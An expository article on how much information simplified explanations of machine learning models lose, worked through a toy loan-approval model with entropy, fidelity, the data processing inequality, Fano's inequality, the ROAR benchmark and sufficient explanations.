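# Information loss in simplified explanations of machine learning models

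## What a simplified explanation is and how its information is measured

A simplified explanation of a machine learning model is a short, understandable account of what the model does or why it gave a particular output. For example, a bank may give a rejected applicant a sentence or two explaining a decision made by a credit model with thousands of numerical parameters. Explainable AI, the research field that develops such explanations, has produced many kinds, nearly all far smaller than the model they describe. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, offers a way to measure how much information they lose.

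In a toy example, a lender's model uses four yes/no facts about an applicant: high income (A), low debt (B), a steady job (C) and an earlier default (D). The facts are independent and each is equally likely to be true or false, so there are 16 equally common kinds of applicant. The model approves an applicant if (A and B) or (C and not D). This model is small enough for a reader to count every loss by hand.

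### The forms an explanation takes

One way to explain a model is to build a surrogate, a simpler model that can run in its place. "Approve if A and B" is a surrogate for the loan model. Craven and Shavlik did this for neural networks in the mid-1990s, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their algorithm, TREPAN, feeds inputs to a trained network, records the outputs, and grows a decision tree that imitates them. In their experiments, they limited the tree to 15 internal nodes.

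A tree like that is a global explanation because it covers every input. A local explanation covers one prediction and perhaps nearby inputs, which is easier. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) points out that a linear model may closely follow a small stretch of a complicated decision boundary even if it fails to follow the whole boundary.

Take an applicant with high income, low debt, no steady job and an earlier default. The model approves. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give compact definitions of the common local explanations, and each of them looks different on this applicant:

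- An anchor is a rule that the applicant satisfies, together with the share of inputs under the rule that get the same decision. Here "high income and low debt" is an anchor with 100% precision, and it covers a quarter of all applicants.
- A counterfactual is the closest input with a different output. The same applicant with high debt would get a refusal.
- A feature attribution gives each feature a score. SHAP, a popular method with roots in game theory, reveals the features one at a time in every possible order, averages over whatever is still hidden, and credits each feature with the mean change it makes. High income and low debt score +0.349 each; the missing job and the default score −0.068 each. The four scores add up to 0.5625, the gap between this decision (counted as 1) and the average approval rate.

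For models with continuous inputs, the gradient is another attribution: it gives the rate at which the output changes as each input moves slightly.

The last form describes the model's internal parts. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, aims to produce such descriptions. For the loan model, the description would be two "and" checks feeding an "or", and this description happens to be complete.

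Most explanations of real models are incomplete, and Sarkar (2022) argues in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that they have to be. The argument starts from a repeated finding in user research that too much information overwhelms people and spoils the explanation. Anything short of a full listing of a model's parameters and activations (the intermediate values a network computes) loses something. If people can only take in so much and models keep growing, "the explanation must lose more detail and nuance".

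People can hold only a limited amount of an explanation in mind at once. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites estimates that short-term memory holds about seven items, or perhaps only three to five, and evaluates explanations made of five highlighted words.

The other half of the argument is weaker, because Sarkar measures a model's complexity by its parameter count. If the loan model had a million extra parameters that never affected a decision, the same one-line rule would still describe it perfectly. Sarkar's own essay mentions the hypothesis that a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could match its performance. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function exactly, is a better candidate for measuring how much a full explanation has to convey. Sarkar also leaves open the important question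 of what the lost information is about.

### Entropy and mutual information on the loan model

Four kinds of applicant have both A and B, four have C without D, and one kind is in both groups. The model therefore approves 7 of the 16 kinds, or 43.75%. We can now measure how uncertain someone who knows only this rate is about the decision for a random applicant.

The standard measure comes from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. For a quantity Y whose possible values y have probabilities p(y), the entropy is

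H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

and the unit is the bit. Shannon showed that, up to the choice of unit, no other formula meets three requirements: it varies smoothly with the probabilities, it grows with the number of equally likely options, and it adds up properly when one choice breaks down into two successive ones. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain. For a yes/no outcome it peaks at 1 bit, when the odds are even. The loan model is close to even:

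H = −(7/16) log₂(7/16) − (9/16) log₂(9/16) ≈ 0.989 bits

Now suppose the person learns what the surrogate "approve if A and B" gives for the applicant, and knows how often surrogate and model go together. If the surrogate approves (4 kinds in 16), the model certainly approves too, and no uncertainty is left. If the surrogate refuses (12 kinds in 16), the model still approves 3 of those 12, the ones with a steady job and no default. A one-in-four chance has an entropy of 0.811 bits. The conditional entropy is the average over both cases:

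H(model | surrogate) = (1/4) × 0 + (3/4) × 0.811 ≈ 0.608 bits

Mutual information is the drop from the first figure to the second:

I(model; surrogate) = 0.9887 − 0.6085 ≈ 0.380 bits

That is about 38% of the output's entropy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports the same kind of ratio, the fraction of the uncertainty about a label that its highlighted words remove.

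Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when the two quantities are independent. Chodrow (2019), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, illustrates this with playing cards. Knowing a card's colour reduces the uncertainty about its suit from 2 bits to 1, but knowing its face value leaves the uncertainty unchanged. Mutual information is also symmetric, as *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (2023) explains when it treats an explanation as a communication channel. In the loan example, the surrogate's output has an entropy of 0.811 bits, and learning the model's decision reduces that to 0.431, so the difference is again 0.380 bits.

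The 38% measures statistical association, whatever the cause. It is not the share of decisions the surrogate gets right, or the share of the model's reasoning it has captured. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes using mutual information to estimate how strongly an internal representation encodes a concept or a label, and notes that such measures do not directly establish causal mechanisms.

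### Fidelity is a different measure

People who build surrogates usually report fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate's output matches the model's. Craven and Shavlik measured it on test examples from four data sets and found values between 85.7% and 95.9%. The loan surrogate disagrees with the model on 3 of the 16 kinds of applicant, so its fidelity is 81.25%, which makes the surrogate look much better than the 38% figure does.

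Some other rules for the same model show how loosely the two numbers hang together:

| Rule standing in for the model | Fidelity | Information about the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Approve if A and B | 81.25% | 0.380 bits |
| Approve if (A and B) or C | 81.25% | 0.438 bits |
| Always refuse | 56.25% | 0 bits |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 0 bits |
| Refuse if A and B, otherwise approve | 18.75% | 0.380 bits |
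| Do the opposite of the model | 0% | 0.989 bits |

If a model refuses more than half of all applicants, the rule "always refuse" agrees with it more than half the time but doesn't help a reader tell which applicants it refuses. A rule that always contradicts the model has zero fidelity, but a reader who knows this can work out every decision by reversing the rule's answer.

Fidelity measures how accurately a reader would predict the model's output by taking the surrogate's output at face value. Mutual information measures how much a reader could learn about the model's output from the surrogate's if they knew exactly how the two were related and drew every possible inference. It gives the surrogate more credit than fidelity does, but it assumes a more capable reader than most explanations will have.

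The first two rows are a less contrived example. Both rules make three errors, so they have the same fidelity, but the first wrongly refuses three kinds of applicant and the second wrongly approves three. The first rule leaves the reader certain only about its approvals, which cover four kinds of applicant, while the second leaves the reader certain about its refusals, which cover six. The information in a rule therefore depends on where its errors fall as well as how many it makes.

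It has long been known that a classifier's accuracy does not determine how much information it carries. Wang and Hu (2007), in *Derivations of Normalized Mutual Information in Binary Classifications*, divide mutual information by the entropy of the target, and show that any constant classifier then scores 0 and an always-wrong one scores 1. In their examples, a classifier with 20% accuracy scores 0.296, about twice as much as one with 70% accuracy. *Specialists Outperform Generalists in Ensemble Classification* (2021) finds that a classifier with 70% accuracy can carry anything from 0.12 bits, if it is 70% sure of every answer, to 0.4 bits, if it is certain about 40% of cases and guesses the rest.

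Scoring the surrogate against a trivial baseline partly fixes the problem with fidelity. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, defines skill as one minus the ratio of the surrogate's squared disagreement with the model to the baseline's. The loan surrogate disagrees with the model on 3 of the 16 kinds of applicant, and an "always refuse" baseline disagrees on 7, so the surrogate's skill is 1 − 3/7, or 0.57. Against a baseline that forecasts a 43.75% chance of approval for everyone, its skill is only 0.24. An empty rule such as "always refuse" no longer scores well under this measure, but readers need to know the baseline to interpret the score.

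Fidelity also depends on who applies. The loan surrogate agrees with the model only 25% of the time among applicants with a steady job and no default, and always agrees with it among everyone else. For a bank whose customers mostly have steady jobs, fidelity would be much lower than 81.25%. Burger measured a similar effect by fitting simple surrogates around 50 points close to a small neural network's decision boundary. The mean squared gap between surrogate and network was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.109 immediately around the point the surrogate was meant to explain.

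Measuring fidelity separately for each outcome can be just as informative. The loan surrogate reproduces all of the model's refusals but only 4 of its 7 kinds of approval. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes measuring fidelity this way when some classes are much more common than others.

Fidelity measures how closely an explanation agrees with the model, whether or not the model is accurate. One of Craven and Shavlik's trees matched the true labels more often (87.6%) than it matched the network it was imitating (85.7%). By contrast, *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found that surrogates could have high fidelity to a network yet miss the gains in prediction that set it apart from simpler models. In several cases, the surrogates did worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data. How much an explanation leaves out is a question about the model, right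 or wrong, so agreement with the model is more relevant here than agreement with the true labels.

### Information about an output, information about a model

The bits counted so far measure information about a fixed model's decision on a randomly chosen applicant. Several formal treatments of explanation use this setting. Wolf, Galanti and Hazan (2019), in *A Formal Approach to Explainability*, call an explanation valid if the model's output can be recovered from it, at least approximately. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) measures how much information an explanation gives about a prediction, given what the user already knows. By this measure, someone who already knows an applicant's income and debt gains 0 bits from the loan surrogate, because they could already work out its output.

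A refused applicant who asks for an explanation already knows the decision but not the model. A measure of what they learn from the explanation must therefore treat the model as the unknown.

There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort 16 kinds of applicant into approvals and refusals. A reader who has no reason to favour any of them needs 16 bits of information to identify the one the lender uses. Learning that the applicant described earlier, with high income, low debt, no steady job and a default, was approved rules out half the possibilities. That leaves 32,768 and gives the reader 1 bit. The anchor is the rule that everyone with high income and low debt is approved. It settles the decision for three more kinds of applicant, which leaves 4,096 possibilities and gives the reader 3 more bits.

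Günther and colleagues use this kind of narrowing, but with sets of candidate functions instead of bits. Their reader starts with a class of plausible models, rules out those that don't fit the prediction, and then rules out those that don't fit the explanation. The reader then asks whether this second step restricts what the model could do on other inputs.

The same calculation applies to the surrogate. Suppose the reader is given the rule "approve if A and B" and correctly told that it matches the model on exactly 13 of the 16 kinds. There are 560 ways to choose the three exceptions, so 560 candidates remain. The reader has gained 6.9 bits and is still 9.1 bits short. The rule provides 0.380 bits on the first question and, when its fidelity is also given, 6.9 bits on the second. Both figures are correct, but they can't be meaningfully compared because they measure reductions in different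 uncertainties. The second figure also depends on the reader's starting assumptions. Someone who already knew that the lender used a short rule would have had fewer than 16 bits to learn.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, similarly distinguish uncertainty about a label from uncertainty about the rule that produces the labels during training. They show that one example can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule, but this happens only when its label was unlikely. If only one of 64 equally likely candidate models would approve a certain applicant, an approval removes 6 bits. Because an approval is improbable, the gain averaged over both possible answers is only about 0.12 bits. A single yes/no answer can never yield more than 1 bit about the model on average.

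The uncertainty can also be about the explanation itself. *The Query Channel* (2026) considers a program that masks some of a model's inputs to find out which k of its d features matter. With no other clue, there are "d choose k" possibilities, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is the uncertainty, in bits, that the program's queries must remove. Finding which two of the loan model's four features an explanation should name takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

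Arguments about the limits of explanation easily shift from one of these unknowns to another. The data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a message cannot add information about its source, holds for all of them, but its conclusion applies only to the source the argument started with. Sarkar's point about unlisted parameters and activations concerns the model and its workings, so it does not show that an explanation must lose information about the output. A letter containing only the word "approved" fully specifies the output, but leaves a reader who knows the applicant's details with 15 bits of uncertainty about the loan model.

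## The data processing inequality and what it rules out

Suppose that X, Y and Z stand in a row, X → Y → Z, so that Z depends on X only through Y. Mathematicians call this a Markov chain. A photocopy of a photocopy is an example: the second copy depends on the original page only by way of the first, so someone holding the first copy could not predict the second any better by looking at the original. The data processing inequality states that in any such chain

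I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The proof uses conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), which is the average number of bits that Y adds about X for someone who already knows Z. A person who ends up knowing both Y and Z has the same total information about X whichever came first. Written out, this is the chain rule:

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y)

In a Markov chain, Z adds nothing about X for someone who knows Y, so the last term is zero. Equating the two lines gives

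I(X; Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

The inequality follows because conditional mutual information is never negative. The equation also shows that the step from Y to Z loses exactly I(X; Y | Z) bits of information about X. This loss is zero when Z is sufficient, meaning that it keeps everything Y held about X. Chodrow proves the theorem this way when Z is a fixed function of Y, and notes that the Markov condition alone is enough. The weaker condition is useful here because many programs that generate explanations make random choices.

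In the earlier example of 65,536 equally likely loan models, a report listing the lender's decisions on the four kinds of applicant with high income and low debt carries 4 bits about which model the lender uses. If a clerk passes on only the first decision, only 1 bit remains. The clerk can reword it, illustrate it or expand it into ten pages, but the reader will still get at most 1 bit about the model unless the clerk adds information from another source.

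### What a reader can learn about the model

For explanations, the most useful chain starts with the unknown model F, passes through the explanation E and ends with B, whatever the reader comes to believe:

F → E → B

If every explanation is a string of L bits, there are 2^L possible explanations, and their entropy is at most L. Therefore

I(F; B) ≤ I(F; E) ≤ H(E) ≤ L

A reader with no other access to the model learns, on average, at most as many bits about it as the explanation contains. A four-bit explanation can pick out one of 16 standard rules, but it leaves a reader who has 16 bits to learn at least 12 bits short on average.

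The inequality also means that some explanations, whatever their length, fail Günther and colleagues' test, which requires an explanation to narrow down the model further than the prediction does. A program might see an applicant's details and the lender's decision, then write a plausible reason without consulting the model. For that applicant, the chain runs from the model to the decision to the reason, so however convincing the reason sounds, it adds nothing about the model beyond what the decision revealed.

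Many readers don't meet the "no other access" condition. A loan officer may have seen hundreds of past decisions, and an auditor may be able to submit test applications. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) gives versions of the inequality that allow for this. If the reader holds side information S, one version conditions both sides on it, I(F; B | S) ≤ I(F; E | S). Another puts everything the reader has seen on the right-hand side, I(F; B) ≤ I(F; E, S), and it covers an auditor who chooses each test based on earlier answers. A 4-bit explanation and three test applications, each approved or denied, therefore yield at most 7 bits about the model.

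Leaving out the reader's side information can give badly wrong answers. Suppose an explanation consists only of the statement that the model makes the same decision on applicants 1 and 2. This gives 0 bits about the decision on applicant 2 to a reader who knows nothing else, but the full bit to a reader who has already seen the decision on applicant 1.

### From bits to wrong guesses

A reader may care less about bits than about the chance of being wrong. Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, converts one into the other. Suppose the reader must name a single model out of M candidates, and let P be the probability that the guess B is wrong. Let W record whether it is wrong. Anyone who knows both the model and the guess also knows W, so adding W to the unknowns changes nothing, and the uncertainty splits in two:

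H(F | B) = H(W | B) + H(F | B, W)

W is a yes/no quantity, so the first part is at most its entropy, h(P), which never exceeds 1 bit. For the second part, a correct guess leaves no uncertainty. A wrong guess, which has probability P, leaves at most M − 1 candidates. This gives Fano's inequality:

H(F | B) ≤ h(P) + P log₂(M − 1)

If the candidates are equally likely, H(F | B) equals log₂ M − I(F; B), and the data processing inequality caps I(F; B) at L. Rounding h(P) up to 1 and M − 1 up to M leaves a simple bound on the error:

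P ≥ 1 − (L + 1) / log₂ M

For the 65,536 loan models, log₂ M is 16. With a 4-bit explanation, the bound is 1 − 5/16, so the reader names the wrong model at least 68.75% of the time.

Fano's bound is correct but loose, and counting gives a much tighter one. A 4-bit explanation is one of 16 messages. Whatever strategy the reader uses, each message leads to one guess, so the reader can be right about at most 16 of the 65,536 models. The chance of success is at most 16/65,536, or 2⁻¹², and the error is at least 1 − 2⁻¹² ≈ 0.9998.

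In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, Smith found the same gap in computer security, where an attacker sees part of a secret number. If a program reveals the last 5 bits of a random 32-bit secret, Fano's inequality shows that the attacker's probability of guessing wrong is at least 0.8125, while the true probability is 0.9999999925.

An average number of bits does not determine how often a guess succeeds. Smith compares two ways of leaking a secret, which also apply to a list of models numbered from 0 to 65,535. In the first scheme, the lender announces the model's number if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise sends the same uninformative message every time. This conveys only 2.17 bits on average, yet the reader identifies the model one time in eight. In the second, the lender always announces the last three binary digits of the number. This conveys 3 bits, but the reader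 identifies the model only one time in 8,192. Fano's inequality depends only on the number of bits, so its bound must also hold for schemes like the first, for which it is nearly tight. A 4-bit explanation cannot work like the first scheme, because naming 8,192 different models takes at least 8,192 different messages. Fano's inequality does not account for this limit on the number of messages, as the counting argument does.

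Smith proposes measuring leakage by the chance of a correct guess instead. When secrets are equally likely and a fixed rule determines the message for each, this measure is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible messages, so the all-or-nothing scheme scores about 13 bits rather than 2.17. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) develops a related quantity, maximal leakage, and shows that it is never smaller than mutual information and can be arbitrarily many times larger. A low average number of bits is therefore weak evidence that readers can rarely work out the model from an explanation.

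Fano's inequality gives a tighter bound when the message is long. For an error of at most 5%, it gives a minimum of 14.2 bits, while counting gives 16. It also applies to noisy or continuous messages, where there is nothing to count. Scarlett and Cevher say one of its main drawbacks is that it is weak outside large-scale limits.

Naming the exact model is a harsh test. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of Fano's inequality for approximate answers, which replaces M with M divided by the largest number of candidates that one guess can be close to. Suppose the reader only has to name a model that agrees with the lender's on at least 13 of the 16 kinds of applicant, which is the fidelity of "approve if A and B". Each guess is that close to 697 models, so Fano's lower bound on the failure rate drops to 0.24. Counting gives a higher bound. With 16 messages, the reader can succeed for at most 16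 × 697 = 11,152 models, or 17% of the total, and so still fails at least 83% of the time.

All these figures rest on the assumption that every model is equally likely, which is unrealistic for the models real lenders use. They measure how hard it is to communicate an arbitrary table of decisions, and a model whose decisions follow a pattern may be far easier to communicate.

### A chain that does not hold

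Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses the inequality to argue that a simple surrogate must make errors. Theorem 3.11 concerns a model f whose output carries h bits about its input X, and a surrogate g whose Kolmogorov complexity K(g), the length of its shortest program, is less than h − c for some constant c. According to the theorem, the surrogate's expected error is then at least of the order of

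2^−(K(g) − I(X; g(X)))

The proof begins by assuming the chain

X → f(X) → g(X)

on the grounds that g is an explanation of f. From this chain, Rao concludes that the surrogate's output cannot carry more information about the input than the model's output does.

But a surrogate is computed from the input. Rao's definition makes an explanation a function on the same inputs as the model, and doesn't require g to depend on the model's outputs. The loan model gives a counterexample to the conclusion. The rule "approve if A" approves exactly half of the 16 kinds of applicant, so its output carries 1 bit about the applicant, while the loan model's output carries 0.989 bits. The Markov condition also fails. Of the nine kinds of applicant that the model refuses, the rule approves three and refuses six, so the applicant's details still help to predict the rule's output once the model's decision is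 known. The violation is much larger for a stricter model. A model that approves only one kind of applicant in 16 has an output entropy of 0.337 bits, about a third of what "approve if A" carries.

The assumed chain holds in special cases, but not for most surrogates. For example, if someone rounds a model's numerical score to the nearest ten, the rounded score depends on the input only through the original score.

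A later step has a worse fault. Rao correctly bounds the entropy of the surrogate's output by the logarithm of the number of values it can take, but then wrongly bounds that logarithm by the length of the surrogate's program. The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, has a very short program, yet when its input is a uniformly random n-bit string, its output has n bits of entropy, however large n is. Rao likens the step to Chaitin's result that a formal system cannot prove more bits of theorems than its axioms contain. That comparison would suit a program that runs without input, but a surrogate can pass information from its input to its output.

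The same function refutes the theorem itself. Let the model and the surrogate both be the identity function on random 1,000-bit strings, so that h = 1,000, and suppose the surrogate's program takes 100 bits. The surrogate satisfies the theorem's condition for any c below 900, so the expected error should be at least on the order of 2⁹⁰⁰. But the error is zero, because the two are identical.

A smaller problem is that Rao's commentary describes an error that grows as the surrogate wastes more of its program length, but in the stated formula more waste makes the guaranteed error smaller. Another is that the proof uses a law from rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, under which error shrinks exponentially with added information but never reaches zero. That law suits some continuous outputs but fails for a yes/no decision, since 0.989 bits about the loan model's output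 remove all the error.

Some of the argument can be saved. The model's output and the surrogate's output are both computed from the input, so the chain

f(X) → X → g(X)

is valid, and it leads to an inequality that also appears in Rao's proof: the information that the two outputs share is at most the entropy of either one. Combined with the correct half of the later step, this means that a surrogate with m possible outputs gives at most log₂ m bits about the model's output. Consider a model that quotes one of 1,000 equally common prices, which is about 10 bits. A decision tree with 16 leaves gives at most 4 of them, so at least 6 bits per quote are lost. For a yes/no model the limit is 1 bit, which is never less than the model's own entropy, and this argument then forces no loss at all on even the simplest rule.

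Program length does limit information in the chain from model to explanation to reader. The surrogate's program is the message in that chain, so a k-bit program can give the reader at most k bits of information about which model the lender uses. Rao correctly shows in an early lemma that at most 2^(k+1) − 1 functions have programs of k bits or fewer. So only that many models, including the identity function, can have an exact explanation that short. Theorem 3.11 mistakenly applies this limit on information about the model to information about the input.

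### A benchmark that rewards lost information

In Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, the inequality does sound work. The target is a popular test of feature attribution methods for images, where the features are pixels. Hooker and colleagues proposed the test, RemOve-And-Retrain or ROAR, in 2019. It runs as follows:

1. Train a network to classify images.
2. Use the attribution method to score the pixels of every training and test image.
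3. Erase the highest-scoring pixels in each image, say the top 30%.
4. Train a new network on the erased images and measure its accuracy on the erased test images.

Lower accuracy in the new network counts as a better result for the attribution method, on the reasoning that if accuracy falls sharply, the method must have found the pixels that mattered. Retraining addresses the objection to earlier tests that a network trained on whole images might fail on partly erased ones simply because it had never seen any.

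Song and colleagues observe that the score depends only on the erased images. It tracks how much information those images still contain about the correct label, but the test is supposed to measure how much information the attribution map contains about the original network. Processing the map can increase one of these quantities while decreasing the other.

Their Theorem 3.1 deals with the information about the network. Let Z stand for the trained network together with the attribution method, A for the map they produce, and Ã for the map after a filter that has access to A and nothing else. For any given image, Z → A → Ã is a genuine Markov chain, and so

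I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

The inequality is conditioned on the image X because a map depends on both the image and the network. No matching inequality covers the information that the erased images hold about the label, because the images erased with A and those erased with Ã come from different procedures, and neither set has to be a processed version of the other.

Theorem 3.2 shows that an attribution map can fully reveal which pixel a network supposedly relies on, yet ROAR can still leave information about the label after erasing the pixel the map scores highest. The proof uses images with two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first pixel. Z is the pixel the network supposedly relies on, chosen with even odds, and the map reveals it by giving that pixel a 2 and the other a 1. ROAR erases the pixel with the higher score. Half the time this is the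 second pixel, so the first pixel still shows the label. The erased images retain 0.344 bits of information about the label, and a retrained classifier can reach at most 75% accuracy.

Suppose a filter replaces the first score with the sum of the two scores and the second score with a slightly smaller number. Every map becomes the same, so it carries no information about the network. But ROAR now always erases the first pixel, the retrained classifier's accuracy falls to 50%, and the ROAR score improves. The original map scored worse because it correctly showed that the network sometimes relied on a useless pixel.

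A two-pixel example could be a curiosity, so Song and colleagues looked for the effect in real image sets. They began with two ways of erasing pixels that ignore the network altogether. One picks pixels at random, and the other erases a single random rectangle of the same total area. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, the retrained network's accuracy was:

| Share of image erased | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
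|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 30% | 72.69% | 43.84% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 70% | 67.72% | 17.05% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

Neither procedure uses any information about the network, yet the rectangle scores much better on ROAR. A network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but a rectangle may remove the whole bird.

This suggested that blurring an attribution map, which clumps the high scores together, would improve its result. The team tried two standard filters, a Gaussian blur and max-pooling, which replaces each score with the highest in its neighbourhood. They tested each filter on nine kinds of map, including some baselines, across three image sets and three erasure levels, averaging five runs per comparison. Max-pooling lowered the retrained accuracy in 74 of the 81 comparisons, and the Gaussian blur did so in 76. ROAD, a later variant designed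 to reduce the test's biases, did no better, with counts of 76 and 78.

Among the unfiltered maps, smoother maps also went with lower accuracy. A straight-line fit on smoothness explained 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the image set and the erasure level. The main exception was Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, so filtering changes them little and gave inconclusive results.

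The counts show which way each comparison went but not by how much, and some of the differences were small. The 81 comparisons are also not independent, because they share image sets and methods. Song and colleagues did not estimate mutual information in these experiments. They didn't need an estimate to show that the filters added no information about the network, because the inequality guarantees this for filters that take only the maps as input. All the tests used images, where neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and the bias may be different in text. Song and colleagues recommend continuing to use ROAR with caution and reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside the scores.

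One defense of the filters is that a blurred map is easier to read, which may well be true. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) proves that processing can increase the information available to someone with limited knowledge. But readability cannot explain the random rectangles, because they contain no information about the network.

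## Sufficient explanations: when nothing about the output is lost

The data processing inequality permits a summary to keep all the information its source contains about the output. Let X be an applicant's details, Y the output that the model computes from them, and T any summary of X. In the chain Y → X → T, the summary is sufficient exactly when I(Y; T) = I(Y; X), which means that someone who knows T would learn nothing more about the output by seeing all of X.

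Sufficiency is older than information theory. Ronald Fisher introduced it in the 1920s for statisticians who want to condense data without losing anything about its unknown source. Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability θ. A sequence of n tosses with k heads has probability θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k), whatever the order. Someone who keeps only k therefore loses nothing about θ. The factorization criterion extends this to any data x. A summary T is sufficient for θ exactly when the probability of the data splits into two factors,

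p(x | θ) = g(T(x), θ) × h(x)

where g depends on the data only through T, and h does not involve θ.

For explanations, the unknown is the output y of a model f. Among the inputs that get output y, a particular input x has probability

p(x | y) = (1/p(y) if f(x) = y, otherwise 0) × p(x)

The factor p(x) corresponds to h. The factor in brackets depends on x through T alone only if T determines f(x). So if a model always gives the same output for the same input, a summary is sufficient exactly when a reader could work out the output from it.

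The loan model has several sufficient summaries. The full details of an applicant take 4 bits. The answers to the model's two checks, "A and B?" and "C and not D?", take 1.62 bits on average. The decision itself takes only 0.989 bits, and no sufficient summary can be coarser, because every one of them determines the decision. By contrast, the values of A and B take 2 bits to state but leave 0.608 bits of uncertainty about the decision. (If a model draws its output at random, as many language models do, the coarsest sufficient summary is the list of probabilities it draws from.)

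### A circular explanation loses nothing

A bank could therefore write "we refused your application because our model refused it" without losing any information about the output, but the letter would be useless as an explanation.

Formal definitions do not always exclude such letters. Wolf and colleagues define complete explanations in addition to the valid ones described earlier, from which a reader can recover the output. An explanation is complete if no information in the input that is independent of the explanation can predict the output. They prove that for yes/no models every valid explanation is complete. An explanation that repeats the output is perfectly valid, and it is also complete because information independent of the output cannot help predict it.

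(Their theorem also gives a number for how badly the leftover information must predict, and this number is wrong. The proof solves a quadratic equation for the square root of the error but reports the solution as the error. Suppose a model approves half of all applicants and the explanation repeats its decision. A second summary that agrees with the decision 89% of the time shares about 0.5 bits with the explanation and errs 11% of the time. The stated formula puts the error at 22% or more. Squaring it gives a correct but weaker bound of 5%.)

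An explanation must therefore meet a further condition. One option, which Günther and colleagues take, is to explain the model instead of the output. The circular letter fails their test because it reveals no more about the model than the decision did. Another is to require causes, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi do in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They ask for explanations that concern the model itself, refer to real parts of it, trace causes through a mechanism and could turn out to be false. The circular letter names no cause, and nothing the model did could contradict it.

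A third option is to restrict what an explanation may contain. If it can only list facts about the input, it cannot repeat the output. Most work on sufficient explanations uses this restriction.

### Features that force the output

A set of features S is sufficient for a prediction if every input that matches the original on S gets the same prediction, whatever the values of its other features. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) sets out this standard definition. If no feature can be removed from S without losing sufficiency, logicians call S a prime implicant explanation or an abductive explanation. An anchor with 100% precision expresses the same kind of sufficiency in the form of a rule.

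The requirement that nothing be superfluous matters because the complete input always determines the output. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) observes that without it, a method could simply report every feature. The two trivial cases are the circular letter, which is too coarse to be useful, and the complete input, which is too long.

The model approves an applicant with high income, low debt, no steady job and no earlier default (A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, D = 0). The table shows how often the decision would change if some features stayed fixed and each of the others were set by a coin toss.

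| Features held fixed | Chance that the decision changes |
|---|---|
| None | 9/16 |
| A (high income) | 3/8 |
| D (no earlier default) | 3/8 |
| C (no steady job) | 3/4 |
| A and C | 1/2 |
| A and D | 1/4 |
| A and B | 0 |

If only A is fixed, for instance, the applicant loses the approval when B is false (probability 1/2) and the other route, "C and not D", fails (probability 3/4). The chance of both is 3/8. Fixing A and B together brings the chance to zero, and no other set does so without a superfluous feature, so "high income and low debt" is this applicant's only minimal sufficient set.

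Other decisions have more than one minimal set. If the applicant also had a steady job, "steady job and no default" would be enough to force an approval too. A refused applicant with low income, high debt, no steady job and a default has four minimal sets, because each pairs one reason the first check fails with one reason the second fails. A lender who reports just one of the four gives a true and sufficient explanation, but the applicant could fix both problems it lists and still be refused. Formal feature attribution, which *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* also describes, combines the sets into a score for each feature. Here each feature belongs to two of the four sets, so each scores one half.

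Such scores can disagree with SHAP. For the applicant in the table, C and D belong to no minimal sufficient set, so they are irrelevant to the prediction under the definition in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*. SHAP still gives them −0.141 and +0.068, compared with +0.318 each for A and B. The clean record gets a positive score because it makes approval more likely when income and debt are not yet known. The relevant features still score highest in this example, but *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* cites cases in which SHAP ranks an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. In those cases, a reader who takes a high score to mean that a feature helped settle the decision would be misled.

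### Allowing a little error

A classifier may take thousands of pixels as input, and a set of pixels that guarantees its output whatever values the other pixels take could be nearly the whole image. A more practical aim is to find a set that almost always preserves the output.

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, turn this into an optimization problem, now known as Rate-Distortion Explanation or RDE. Take an input x and a set S of its features. Let y be a random input that agrees with x on S and takes its other values from some chosen distribution. The distortion of S is

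D(S) = E[½ (f(x) − f(y))²]

and the rate-distortion function is the size of the smallest set that keeps distortion within a limit ε:

R(ε) = min { |S| : D(S) ≤ ε }

The terms come from the theory of lossy compression, which measures rate in bits. Here, the rate is the number of features fixed for one input. For a yes/no model, the distortion is half the chance that the output changes. For the loan applicant, the distortion is 9/32 with no features fixed, 3/16 with A fixed and 0 with A and B fixed, so R(9/32) = 0, R(3/16) = 1 and R(0) = 2.

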